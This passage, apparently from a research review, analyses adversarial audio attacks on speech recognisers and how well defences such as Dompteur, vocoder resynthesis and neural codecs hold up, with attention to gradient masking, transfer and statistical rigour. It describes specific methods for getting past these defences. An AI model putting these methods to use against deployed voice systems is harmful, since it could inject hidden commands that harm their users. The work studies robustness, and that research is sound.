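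A model that reads raw samples still divides the recording into steps of fixed length. When a microphone picks up an attack, those steps may start at different points in the sound than when the attacker computed it. To allow for this when attacking wav2vec 2.0, Protopopov added a random length of silence at both ends in every round. Without these random shifts, the best attack's exact successes fell from four in ten plays to one in ten, and its target WER rose from 9% to 24%.

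### What it means when an attack fails

Since an ordinary front end gives little protection, several teams have designed others to make attacks harder. An attack can fail against such a front end for three reasons. The front end may block it, so that even an attacker who knows every detail can't get the chosen transcript. The attack may work only with noise that people would notice. Or the attacker may have computed the noise without taking the front end into account, in which case a better informed attack would work.

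No front end can block every attack if the added sound can be arbitrarily loud. As *Dompteur* points out, an attacker can always replace the original audio with a recording of someone speaking the command, and a recogniser that rejected this would also reject its users. Any claim that a front end blocks attacks must therefore specify a limit on how loud the added sound may be.

### Removing what people cannot hear

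Dompteur is a version of Kaldi designed to make attacks audible, on the assumption that they will succeed. Its first filter calculates the hearing threshold for every frequency in every short stretch of the recording, as the masking attacks do, and sets everything below the threshold to zero. Raising the threshold by a chosen number of decibels, Φ, removes more of the sound. The second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered audio.

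The Dompteur paper's tests on ordinary speech suggest that an unmodified recogniser uses sound that people can't hear. Removing the inaudible parts from the test recordings raised standard Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur's rate was 6.10% on filtered recordings and 6.33% on unfiltered ones, so it had learned to recognise speech without the inaudible parts.

The attack on Dompteur extended the 2018 attack on Kaldi. The attacker knew both filters and sent the gradient back through them, setting it to zero wherever a filter had removed the sound. The added noise could be as loud as needed. The recordings, the target and the four step sizes were the same as in the paper's attack on unmodified Kaldi, and the researchers kept the successful attack with the quietest noise for each recording. A negative segmental SNR means that the added noise is stronger than the speech.

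| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, noise hidden under the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
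| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure is the difference between Kaldi with hidden noise and Dompteur with a 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded, so the Dompteur average comes from just two recordings. The 6 dB margin gives a more reliable estimate because 46 attacks succeeded. The noise there was 13.4 dB stronger than in the attack on Kaldi that hid the noise, and 10.5 dB stronger than in the one that did not try to hide it.

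With a margin of 14 dB, no attack succeeded, and the word error rate on ordinary speech rose to 7.83%. Working attacks must still exist, but the method used did not find them. At that error rate, the recogniser would usually understand a person saying "send secret financial report", and with no limit on loudness, the attacker could turn any of the recordings into a recording of that sentence.

The way it handled the gradient may be part of the reason. If the filter removes a component of the sound, the gradient for that component is zero, even when making the component louder would get it past the filter. The results also depended heavily on step size. With a 6 dB margin, the attack succeeded on 10, 22, 42 and 43 of the 50 recordings at the four step sizes. Larger steps succeeded more often but added much more noise, so a better method might find quieter attacks than those in the table.

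The filter that removes inaudible sound accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers used only the frequency filter, the segmental SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB across six frequency ranges, because the attacker moved the noise into the frequencies that remained. When the filter removed everything above 3,000 Hz, 11 or 12 out of 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 17 to 20 for the wider ranges.

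The weakest setting, a margin of 0 dB, gave no protection for music. All 50 attacks succeeded, at an average of 26.4 dB, compared with 45 at 23.3 dB for the unhidden attack on standard Kaldi. With a margin of 12 dB, only three succeeded, at 1.9 dB.

To test whether people notice the noise, the researchers asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of original and altered audio. Listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from the attacks on standard Kaldi. For the strongest version tested, the researchers picked the cleanest successful examples, so a typical attack on that version should be even more obvious. This is good evidence that Dompteur makes this attack audible, although a listener would hear heavy noise rather than the hidden command.

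### Rebuilding the speech with a vocoder

A front end can also discard the original waveform and generate a new one. One of the defences in *WaveGuard* reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, a coarse picture of its energy over time and frequency, and converts that back into sound. In the paper's tests, an attacker who knew about the conversion could not easily get past it without adding clearly audible noise.

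Żelasko and colleagues used a vocoder, a neural network that generates speech from a spectrogram, as a defence. They trained it on 100,000 LibriSpeech recordings, so its output should resemble ordinary speech even when the input contains adversarial noise. They also tested a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the recording before recognition. The table shows how well both defences worked against the two-stage masking attack. A defence works well if the target WER is high and the true WER, measured against what the speaker said, is low.

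| Defence | DeepSpeech 2, target WER | DeepSpeech 2, true WER | Espresso, target WER | Espresso, true WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 102.4% | 4.0% | 102.6% |
| Random noise | 80.1% | 98.8% | 24.7% | 103.0% |
| Vocoder | 101.8% | 48.0% | 100.1% | 37.4% |
| Vocoder, recogniser trained with noise | 102.4% | 37.2% | 101.7% | 15.8% |
| The same, attacked together with the vocoder | 93.0% | 97.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

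With both Espresso and DeepSpeech 2, the vocoder kept the attacker's sentence out of the transcript and recovered much of what the speaker had said. It worked best with Espresso trained on noisy recordings, which got about five in six words right under attack. On clean speech, the vocoder raised the word error rate from 4.4% to 5.3% for Espresso and from 10.9% to 14.1% for DeepSpeech 2.

But the attacker in those tests did not know about the vocoder. In the last row, the attacker sent the gradient through both the vocoder and DeepSpeech 2. The true WER rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, so the vocoder had helped recover the speaker's words only when the attacker ignored it. The target WER stayed at 93.0%, and Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder is useful even when the attacker knows about it.

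That conclusion rests on a short attack. For DeepSpeech 2, Żelasko and colleagues ran at most 100 steps in the first stage and 25 in the second, and initially allowed no sample of the added sound to exceed 0.01. They describe no separate settings for the joint attack, which had to work through a second large network. Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 steps on a recogniser without a vocoder. The vocoder may make a chosen sentence harder to force, but showing whether it blocks the sentence or only slows the attacker down would take a longer attack with a looser limit. Żelasko and colleagues did not attack Espresso and the vocoder together because it required too much computation.

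### Random noise and the loudness of the attack

Random noise disturbed the targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 far more than the one on Espresso, with a target WER of 80.1% against 24.7%. A difference in attack strength is a simpler explanation for this gap than the difference between CTC and attention models. The random noise had a root-mean-square level of 0.01, equal to the starting peak limit for the attack on DeepSpeech 2, so it was probably at least as strong as the sound that attack added. The attack on Espresso had a far higher limit and could be much louder.

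Neither system recovered the speaker's words, and word error rates against the true transcript stayed close to 100%. The noise also roughly doubled DeepSpeech 2's word error rate on clean speech, to 20.9%, and nearly tripled Espresso's, to 11.9%. An attacker who expects the noise needs a moderately louder perturbation, by about 10 dB in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. On Joshi and colleagues' hybrid, the noise even helped the attacker.

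### Codecs that really do break the gradient

Neural audio codecs compress speech into a short code and rebuild it, using a step that gradients can't pass through. The codec turns the sound into vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. A second codebook then encodes the error left by the first, and so on. Suppose a codebook has only the entries 0 and 1. The values 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so a small change has no effect and the derivative is zero. The output jumps to 1 at 0.5.

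*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* placed the codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacks were meant only to cause errors, and each ran for 100 steps. The study compared three ways an attacker could handle the codec.

The simplest attack ignored the codec. With a peak limit of 0.001, it gave Whisper a word error rate of 38.5% without a codec, but only 8.9% to 11.1% with one. An intermediate number of codebooks seemed best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the adversarial noise.

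Another way is to run the codec normally but compute the gradient as if its output changed exactly as much as its input. Carlini and Wagner had used this trick to get past MP3 compression. At a perturbation limit of 0.005, Whisper's word error rate under this attack was about 7% with each neural codec, compared with 76.8% for an attack on Whisper alone. The attack's loss had barely moved, so the gradient was probably a poor guide.

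The most effective attack replaced the abrupt choice of codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries, with the nearest weighted most. In the example above, with moderate smoothing, an input of 0.30 gives an output of 0.401 and 0.31 gives 0.406, so the attacker can see which direction helps. The attack gradually reduced the smoothing, and the researchers tested the results on the real codec. The attack substantially raised error rates when the codec used few or an intermediate number of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of an intermediate number.

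Much of the codecs' apparent protection therefore came from attacks that handled the codebooks badly. The researchers used one smoothing schedule for all the codecs, so attacks tuned to each codec might do more damage. They left targeted attacks to future work, so the results don't show whether a codec would stop an attacker from forcing a chosen sentence.

### Attacks that start from the features

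An attacker can also use a vocoder, which turns speech features back into sound. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert clean speech into features with WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, change those features by up to 10% of their overall size, and pass the result through a vocoder. The attack runs for 50 steps and uses gradients from Whisper-small to make the correct transcript unlikely, but it never computes gradients through any defence.

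Liao and colleagues compared it with ordinary attacks that add noise to the waveform, on LibriSpeech recordings. VMI-FGSM is one of these, designed to carry over to models the attacker can't access, and AudioPure is a generative model that cleans up the audio before recognition. The figures are Whisper-small's word error rates, so a higher number means more damage:

| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
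|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

All three defences look strong when tested only with PGD. The altered features get past them even though the attacker did not account for any defence, probably because these front ends are designed to remove added noise and preserve whatever sounds like speech. The advantage over other attacks is not always large. VMI-FGSM did almost as much damage against WaveGuard.

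Ten volunteers also judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals, and they got only 5.47% of the words wrong when transcribing the altered speech. An attack can therefore still be hard to hear when the attacker is forced to work with speech-like sound. However, Liao and colleagues tried only to cause errors, and making a recogniser output a chosen sentence in this way could require much larger changes to the features.

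## How far the measured differences can be trusted

When an attack makes a recogniser output the attacker's sentence, the distortion it added is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better attack might have succeeded with a quieter added sound. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not find a sound that works, and a better attack might have found one.

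This matters most when researchers compare two recognisers. For a given recording and target, let d be the level in decibels of the quietest sound that would work, and g the number of decibels by which the attack overshoots it. Researchers measure d + g, so for recognisers A and B:

measured difference = (d(A) − d(B)) + (g(A) − g(B))

Only d(A) − d(B), the difference between the smallest distortions that fool the two recognisers, shows which is harder to attack. The rest of the measured difference depends on how well the attack suits each recogniser, and it can be large. On DeepSpeech with greedy search, Carlini and Wagner cut their average distortion by 7 dB just by changing the loss function, so their original attack had probably added at least 7 dB more distortion than it needed.

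### Gradients that lead an attack astray

Gradient masking can make an attack overshoot badly or fail. It can arise when a model is very confident, because its gradients then almost vanish. Suppose an attack tries to make the correct letter less likely, and the model gives that letter a probability p. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the letter's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is p − 1, which is −0.1 at p = 0.9 but only −0.000001 at p = 0.999999. Attacks such as PGD rescale the gradient, but rounding errors can still be larger than the gradient itself. An attack can therefore fail on a model that isn't hard to fool. If the attack instead works on the gap between the two highest raw scores, the derivative with respect to the highest score is 1, however confident the model is.

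Besides changing the loss, researchers can run more steps, restart from different points, or adapt the attack to the model. More steps help while the target WER is still falling, as it was on Das and Chau's attention model. But an attack can stop improving even when a stronger one could do more. Pizarro and colleagues tried an evolutionary attack, which uses no gradients and aims only to cause errors. Running it for 2,000 rounds instead of 1,000 changed the word error rate by no more than about three points on any of their seven models. On the English LSTM attention model without a language model, the rate stayed below 25%, while PGD raised it to 95%.

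Restarting an attack from different points helps when gradient descent has settled on a poor solution, as may have happened with Joshi and colleagues' hybrid. Trying several step sizes helps for the same reason, as it did in the *Dompteur* tests on ordinary Kaldi.

Evolutionary attacks are usually weak, but they don't use gradients, so they are a useful check on results that misleading gradients may have distorted. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, the attention models had lower error rates than the CTC models with the same encoders under PGD, but not under an evolutionary attack. The evolutionary attack raised the word error rate from 5.0% to 25.5% on the LSTM attention model and from 6.2% to 24.3% on its CTC version. For the Transformer, the rate rose from 4.1% to 21.6% with attention and from 5.9% to 20.6% with CTC. This fits Olivier and Raj's suspicion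 that gradient masking explains the attention decoder's apparent protection, though an attack that only causes errors gives limited evidence about how hard it is to make a model output a chosen sentence.

Adapting an attack to a defence also takes more than one try. Pizarro and colleagues built a detector that looks for uncertainty in the recogniser's output probabilities, then attacked the recogniser and detector together. One version of the attack lowered its loudness limit after every success. Given one attacked and one clean recording, the detector picked out the attacked one at least 96% of the time on all seven models. A second version kept the limit fixed for the first 500 of its 1,000 steps, and the figure fell to between 25% and 43%, which is worse than guessing. Testing only the first version would have made the detector look almost unbeatable. The second version did need much more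 noise, with a peak-level distortion of −14 dB instead of −33 dB on the English LSTM model without a language model.

### One sound, two decibel figures

To convert peak-level distortion into an energy SNR, one needs the crest factor of each sound, which is the ratio of its peak to its root-mean-square level, in decibels:

SNR = −(peak-level distortion) − crest factor of the speech + crest factor of the noise

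In the earlier example of a steady hiss at −40 dB, the crest factor is 20 dB for the speech and 0 dB for the hiss, so the SNR is 40 − 20 + 0 = 20 dB.

Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB on DeepSpeech therefore can't be ranked against the SNR of 37 dB that Olivier and Raj measured on their Transformer attention model. Anyone who ignored the units would conclude that the Transformer needed noise 6 dB quieter. If the speech has a crest factor of 20 dB, the DeepSpeech figure corresponds to an SNR of 11 dB for noise that stays at its limit throughout, and 23 dB for noise with a crest factor of 12 dB, as in an ordinary random hiss. The gap would then be between 14 and 26 dB. (The SNR formula printed in Olivier and Raj's paper has the factor 20 inside the logarithm, but the one they use to set the noise level in PGD matches the usual definition.)

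Pizarro and colleagues measured the same noise both by peak and by segmental SNR. The two measures sometimes disagree about which noise is louder:

| Model and attack | Peak-level distortion | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM attention model, evolutionary attack | −33.6 dB | 6.5 dB |
| The same model, PGD | −25.9 dB | 15.1 dB |
| The same model, Carlini and Wagner's attack | −33.3 dB | 14.9 dB |
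| Mandarin CTC model, Carlini and Wagner's attack | −31.4 dB | 22.2 dB |

The evolutionary attack's noise is about 8 dB quieter than PGD's by peak level but about 9 dB louder by segmental SNR, on the same model and recordings. Segmental SNR gives a lot of weight to noise in pauses, where the speech has little energy, while peak level does not depend on where the noise falls. The ranking of the CTC and attention models under Carlini and Wagner's attack also depends on the measure. The two models differ in language and encoder as well, so neither ranking would show which design is harder to attack.

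### A hundred recordings and one training run

Olivier and Raj's attack succeeded on 66 of 100 recordings for the LSTM attention model and on 91 of 100 for the CTC version. If the recordings are a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56 to 75% and 84 to 95%. They don't overlap, so the difference is real for these two models and this attack. The attack succeeded on all 100 recordings for each of the other five models they tested, which gives an interval of about 96 to 100%. Success rates therefore can't distinguish those five models, and only the noise level might distinguish them.

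These intervals account for the choice of recordings but not for variation between training runs. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights can produce a network that is easier or harder to attack. Suppose the success rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). The difference between two separately trained networks would then have a standard deviation of about 21 points, even if their designs were equally vulnerable, and a gap of 25 points or more would occur about one time in four. Attacking 10,000 recordings instead of 100 would narrow the confidence intervals but would not reduce this variation. Olivier and Raj's CTC and attention versions came from the same training run, which removes differences between their encoders, but each type of encoder was trained only once.

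### Weaknesses that belong to one trained model

Attempts to reuse adversarial recordings partly show how much a new training run changes a model's weaknesses. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformer CTC models that differed only in their random seed. For each model, they computed noise at an SNR of 30 dB that was meant only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. The attack worked on 96 to 100% of the recordings against the model used to compute it, but on only 11 to 28% (18% on average) against the other four. They had left out recordings that already began with "But", so the 18% suggests that the models share some weaknesses. Still, most of what the attack exploited was specific to one trained model.

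Attacks that target whole sentences transfer even less well. Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models with different seeds and tried to make them output phrases such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack or the 239,968 made with PGD worked on another model. The result was the same for models trained with identical seeds, because parallel arithmetic on graphics cards is not exactly repeatable. Examples transferred only when the target was very close to the original transcript. When the target was the model's second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones worked on another model.

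The large trial counts overstate the precision of the results. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n, or about 0.02% for 17,243 trials. But all the examples came from 98 recordings, and several could come from the same recording and phrase. If only the recordings count as independent, the limit is about 3%.

A failure to transfer, like any failed attack, may only show that the attack was weak. *SoK* attributes the zero transfer rate to a property of speech recognisers, but *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the examples were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. It cites *CommanderSong*, which used a model of random noise to make examples for Kaldi work on a recogniser from the company iFlytek. The PGD test partly answers this objection, since Abdullah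 and colleagues kept only examples that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target with high confidence. However, Olivier and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the attack's settings. Leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, slowed the attack on the network they were using but made its noise more effective on others.

Even with those settings, pretraining on speech without transcripts made the biggest difference, because models trained this way seem to share many weaknesses. Olivier and colleagues computed noise on such models and tested it on others. Success, measured as one minus the target WER, was 50 to 81% on six other models pretrained on similar speech, but only 6 to 8% on four models without this kind of pretraining. Making the noise louder, from an SNR of 30 dB to 22 dB, increased success on most of the pretrained models but reduced it to 1 to 4%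 on those four.

Models adapted from the same public recogniser also inherit its weaknesses. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, adapted four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Noise they computed using only the public versions, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, raised the average word error rate of the adapted ones from 16.4% to 92.6%. They tested only noise meant to cause errors, so noise meant to produce a chosen sentence might not transfer as well. Still, attacking five adaptations of Whisper probably gives evidence closer to that from one training run than from five.

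Training runs that produce different weaknesses may also produce different levels of resistance, but those weaknesses could instead be equally easy to exploit. The attacks on the five Conformers succeeded almost equally often on the models they were made for, but adding one word is so easy that this could happen even if the models differed greatly in the noise required. No published study seems to have measured how the quietest successful noise varies between training runs of the same design.

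### The same design at 66% and 98%

Pizarro and colleagues used Olivier and Raj's attack code on an LSTM attention model much like theirs and succeeded on 98 of 100 recordings instead of 66. The 95% interval for 98 out of 100 is about 93 to 99%, so chance in the choice of recordings doesn't explain the gap. Several other things differed:

| | Olivier and Raj | Pizarro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
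| Recordings | 100 from LibriSpeech's clean test set | 100 of at most five seconds |
| Target | Whichever of three sentences was closest in length | A different sentence for each recording, with as many word pieces as the original |
| Word pieces in the vocabulary | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary WER | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Model | Supplied by SpeechBrain | Trained by the researchers |

The short recordings and better-matched targets probably explain much of the gap. Where the target was one of only three sentences, some recordings must have received one much longer or shorter than the speech. In a recurrent encoder, the gradient also has to pass back through more steps when the recording is long. The number of word pieces probably does not explain all of the gap, because Pizarro and colleagues also reached 98% on a model with 5,000 pieces and a language model. But Pizzi and colleagues, who used the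 same code, reached only 88.3% on a similar model with 5,000 pieces.

No study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Changing them together shifted the success rate on LSTM attention models by 32 points, which is more than the 25-point gap between attention and CTC in Olivier and Raj's LSTM pair.

### What else differs between the designs

The 3 dB gap between the attention and CTC versions of Olivier and Raj's Transformer is small enough to have other causes. A difference in model size could produce it, since their large wav2vec model needed noise 3 dB louder than the base model did. A target 30 characters longer could also produce it, by Carlini and Wagner's estimate of 0.1 dB per character. Changing the type of encoder made a far larger difference.

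Even in pairs that shared an encoder, the models also differed in accuracy, with the attention versions making 1.1 to 1.8 fewer errors per hundred words on clean speech than the CTC versions. The attention versions may have been harder to attack because they were more accurate, or because of attention itself. The accuracy gap matters particularly for attacks meant only to cause errors, because the less accurate model makes more errors even without an attack.

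Olivier and Raj's models also use different output units, with 31 characters for wav2vec and 5,000 word pieces for the LSTMs and Transformers. A 40-character sentence might require 40 correct outputs with characters but only ten with word pieces, though each word piece has many more alternatives. The training data differed too, so comparing wav2vec with the Transformers mixes the effects of output design, output units and training data.

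### A fairer experiment

A fair test would give all four designs the same encoder architecture, training recordings and, where possible, output units. A hybrid predicts HMM states, so its units can't exactly match those of the other designs. The hybrid's search graph could use a language model in which every word is equally likely, and the CTC model could use the same dictionary and graph. Researchers could then see how much of any difference comes from the graph. They would train every network from scratch, several times per design, and repeat everything with a second type of encoder. If one design recognised clean speech better, they could compare networks saved at points in training where their accuracy was equal.

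The researchers would attack every network using the same recordings and targets, in several length bands. The targets would include both ordinary commands and unlikely word sequences. For each network, the researchers would try several losses, step sizes and starting points, and keep the quietest noise that made the network output the exact target using its normal search. They would double the number of steps until the noise level stopped falling. To help expose gradient masking, they would check that neither an attack without gradients nor noise made for another network beat the main attack at the same noise level.

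Results should include failed attacks, because averaging only the successes can make a more resistant recogniser look easier to attack. Suppose the quietest successful noise on recogniser A has SNRs of 35, 25 and 15 dB on three recordings. Recogniser B has the same first two figures, but the third attack fails. The successes average 25 dB for A and 30 dB for B. A higher SNR means quieter noise, so B looks easier to attack even though it resisted once. Olivier and Raj don't state whether their averages of 14 and 23 dB for the LSTM pair include failures. A better summary would be a curve showing what share of attacks succeed at or below each noise level, with one curve for peak level and another for energy, plus a measure of how audible the noise is to listeners.

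The experiment can detect smaller differences if each design is trained more times. Suppose the average noise level varies between runs of the same design with a standard deviation of 3 dB (again an invented figure). With five runs per design, the 95% interval for the difference between two designs is about ±4.4 dB, which is too wide to establish a gap of 3 dB. With 20 runs per design, it is about ±1.9 dB. Attacking 20 runs of each of four designs on 100 recordings, with five settings each, takes 40,000 attacks. At five minutes per attack, ten graphics cards would need about two weeks. Training the 80 networks and repeating the work for the second encoder would take additional time.

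If the output design itself affects how hard a recogniser is to attack, the gap should appear with both recurrent and Transformer encoders. If it appears only with recurrent encoders, it comes from the combination of encoder and output design.
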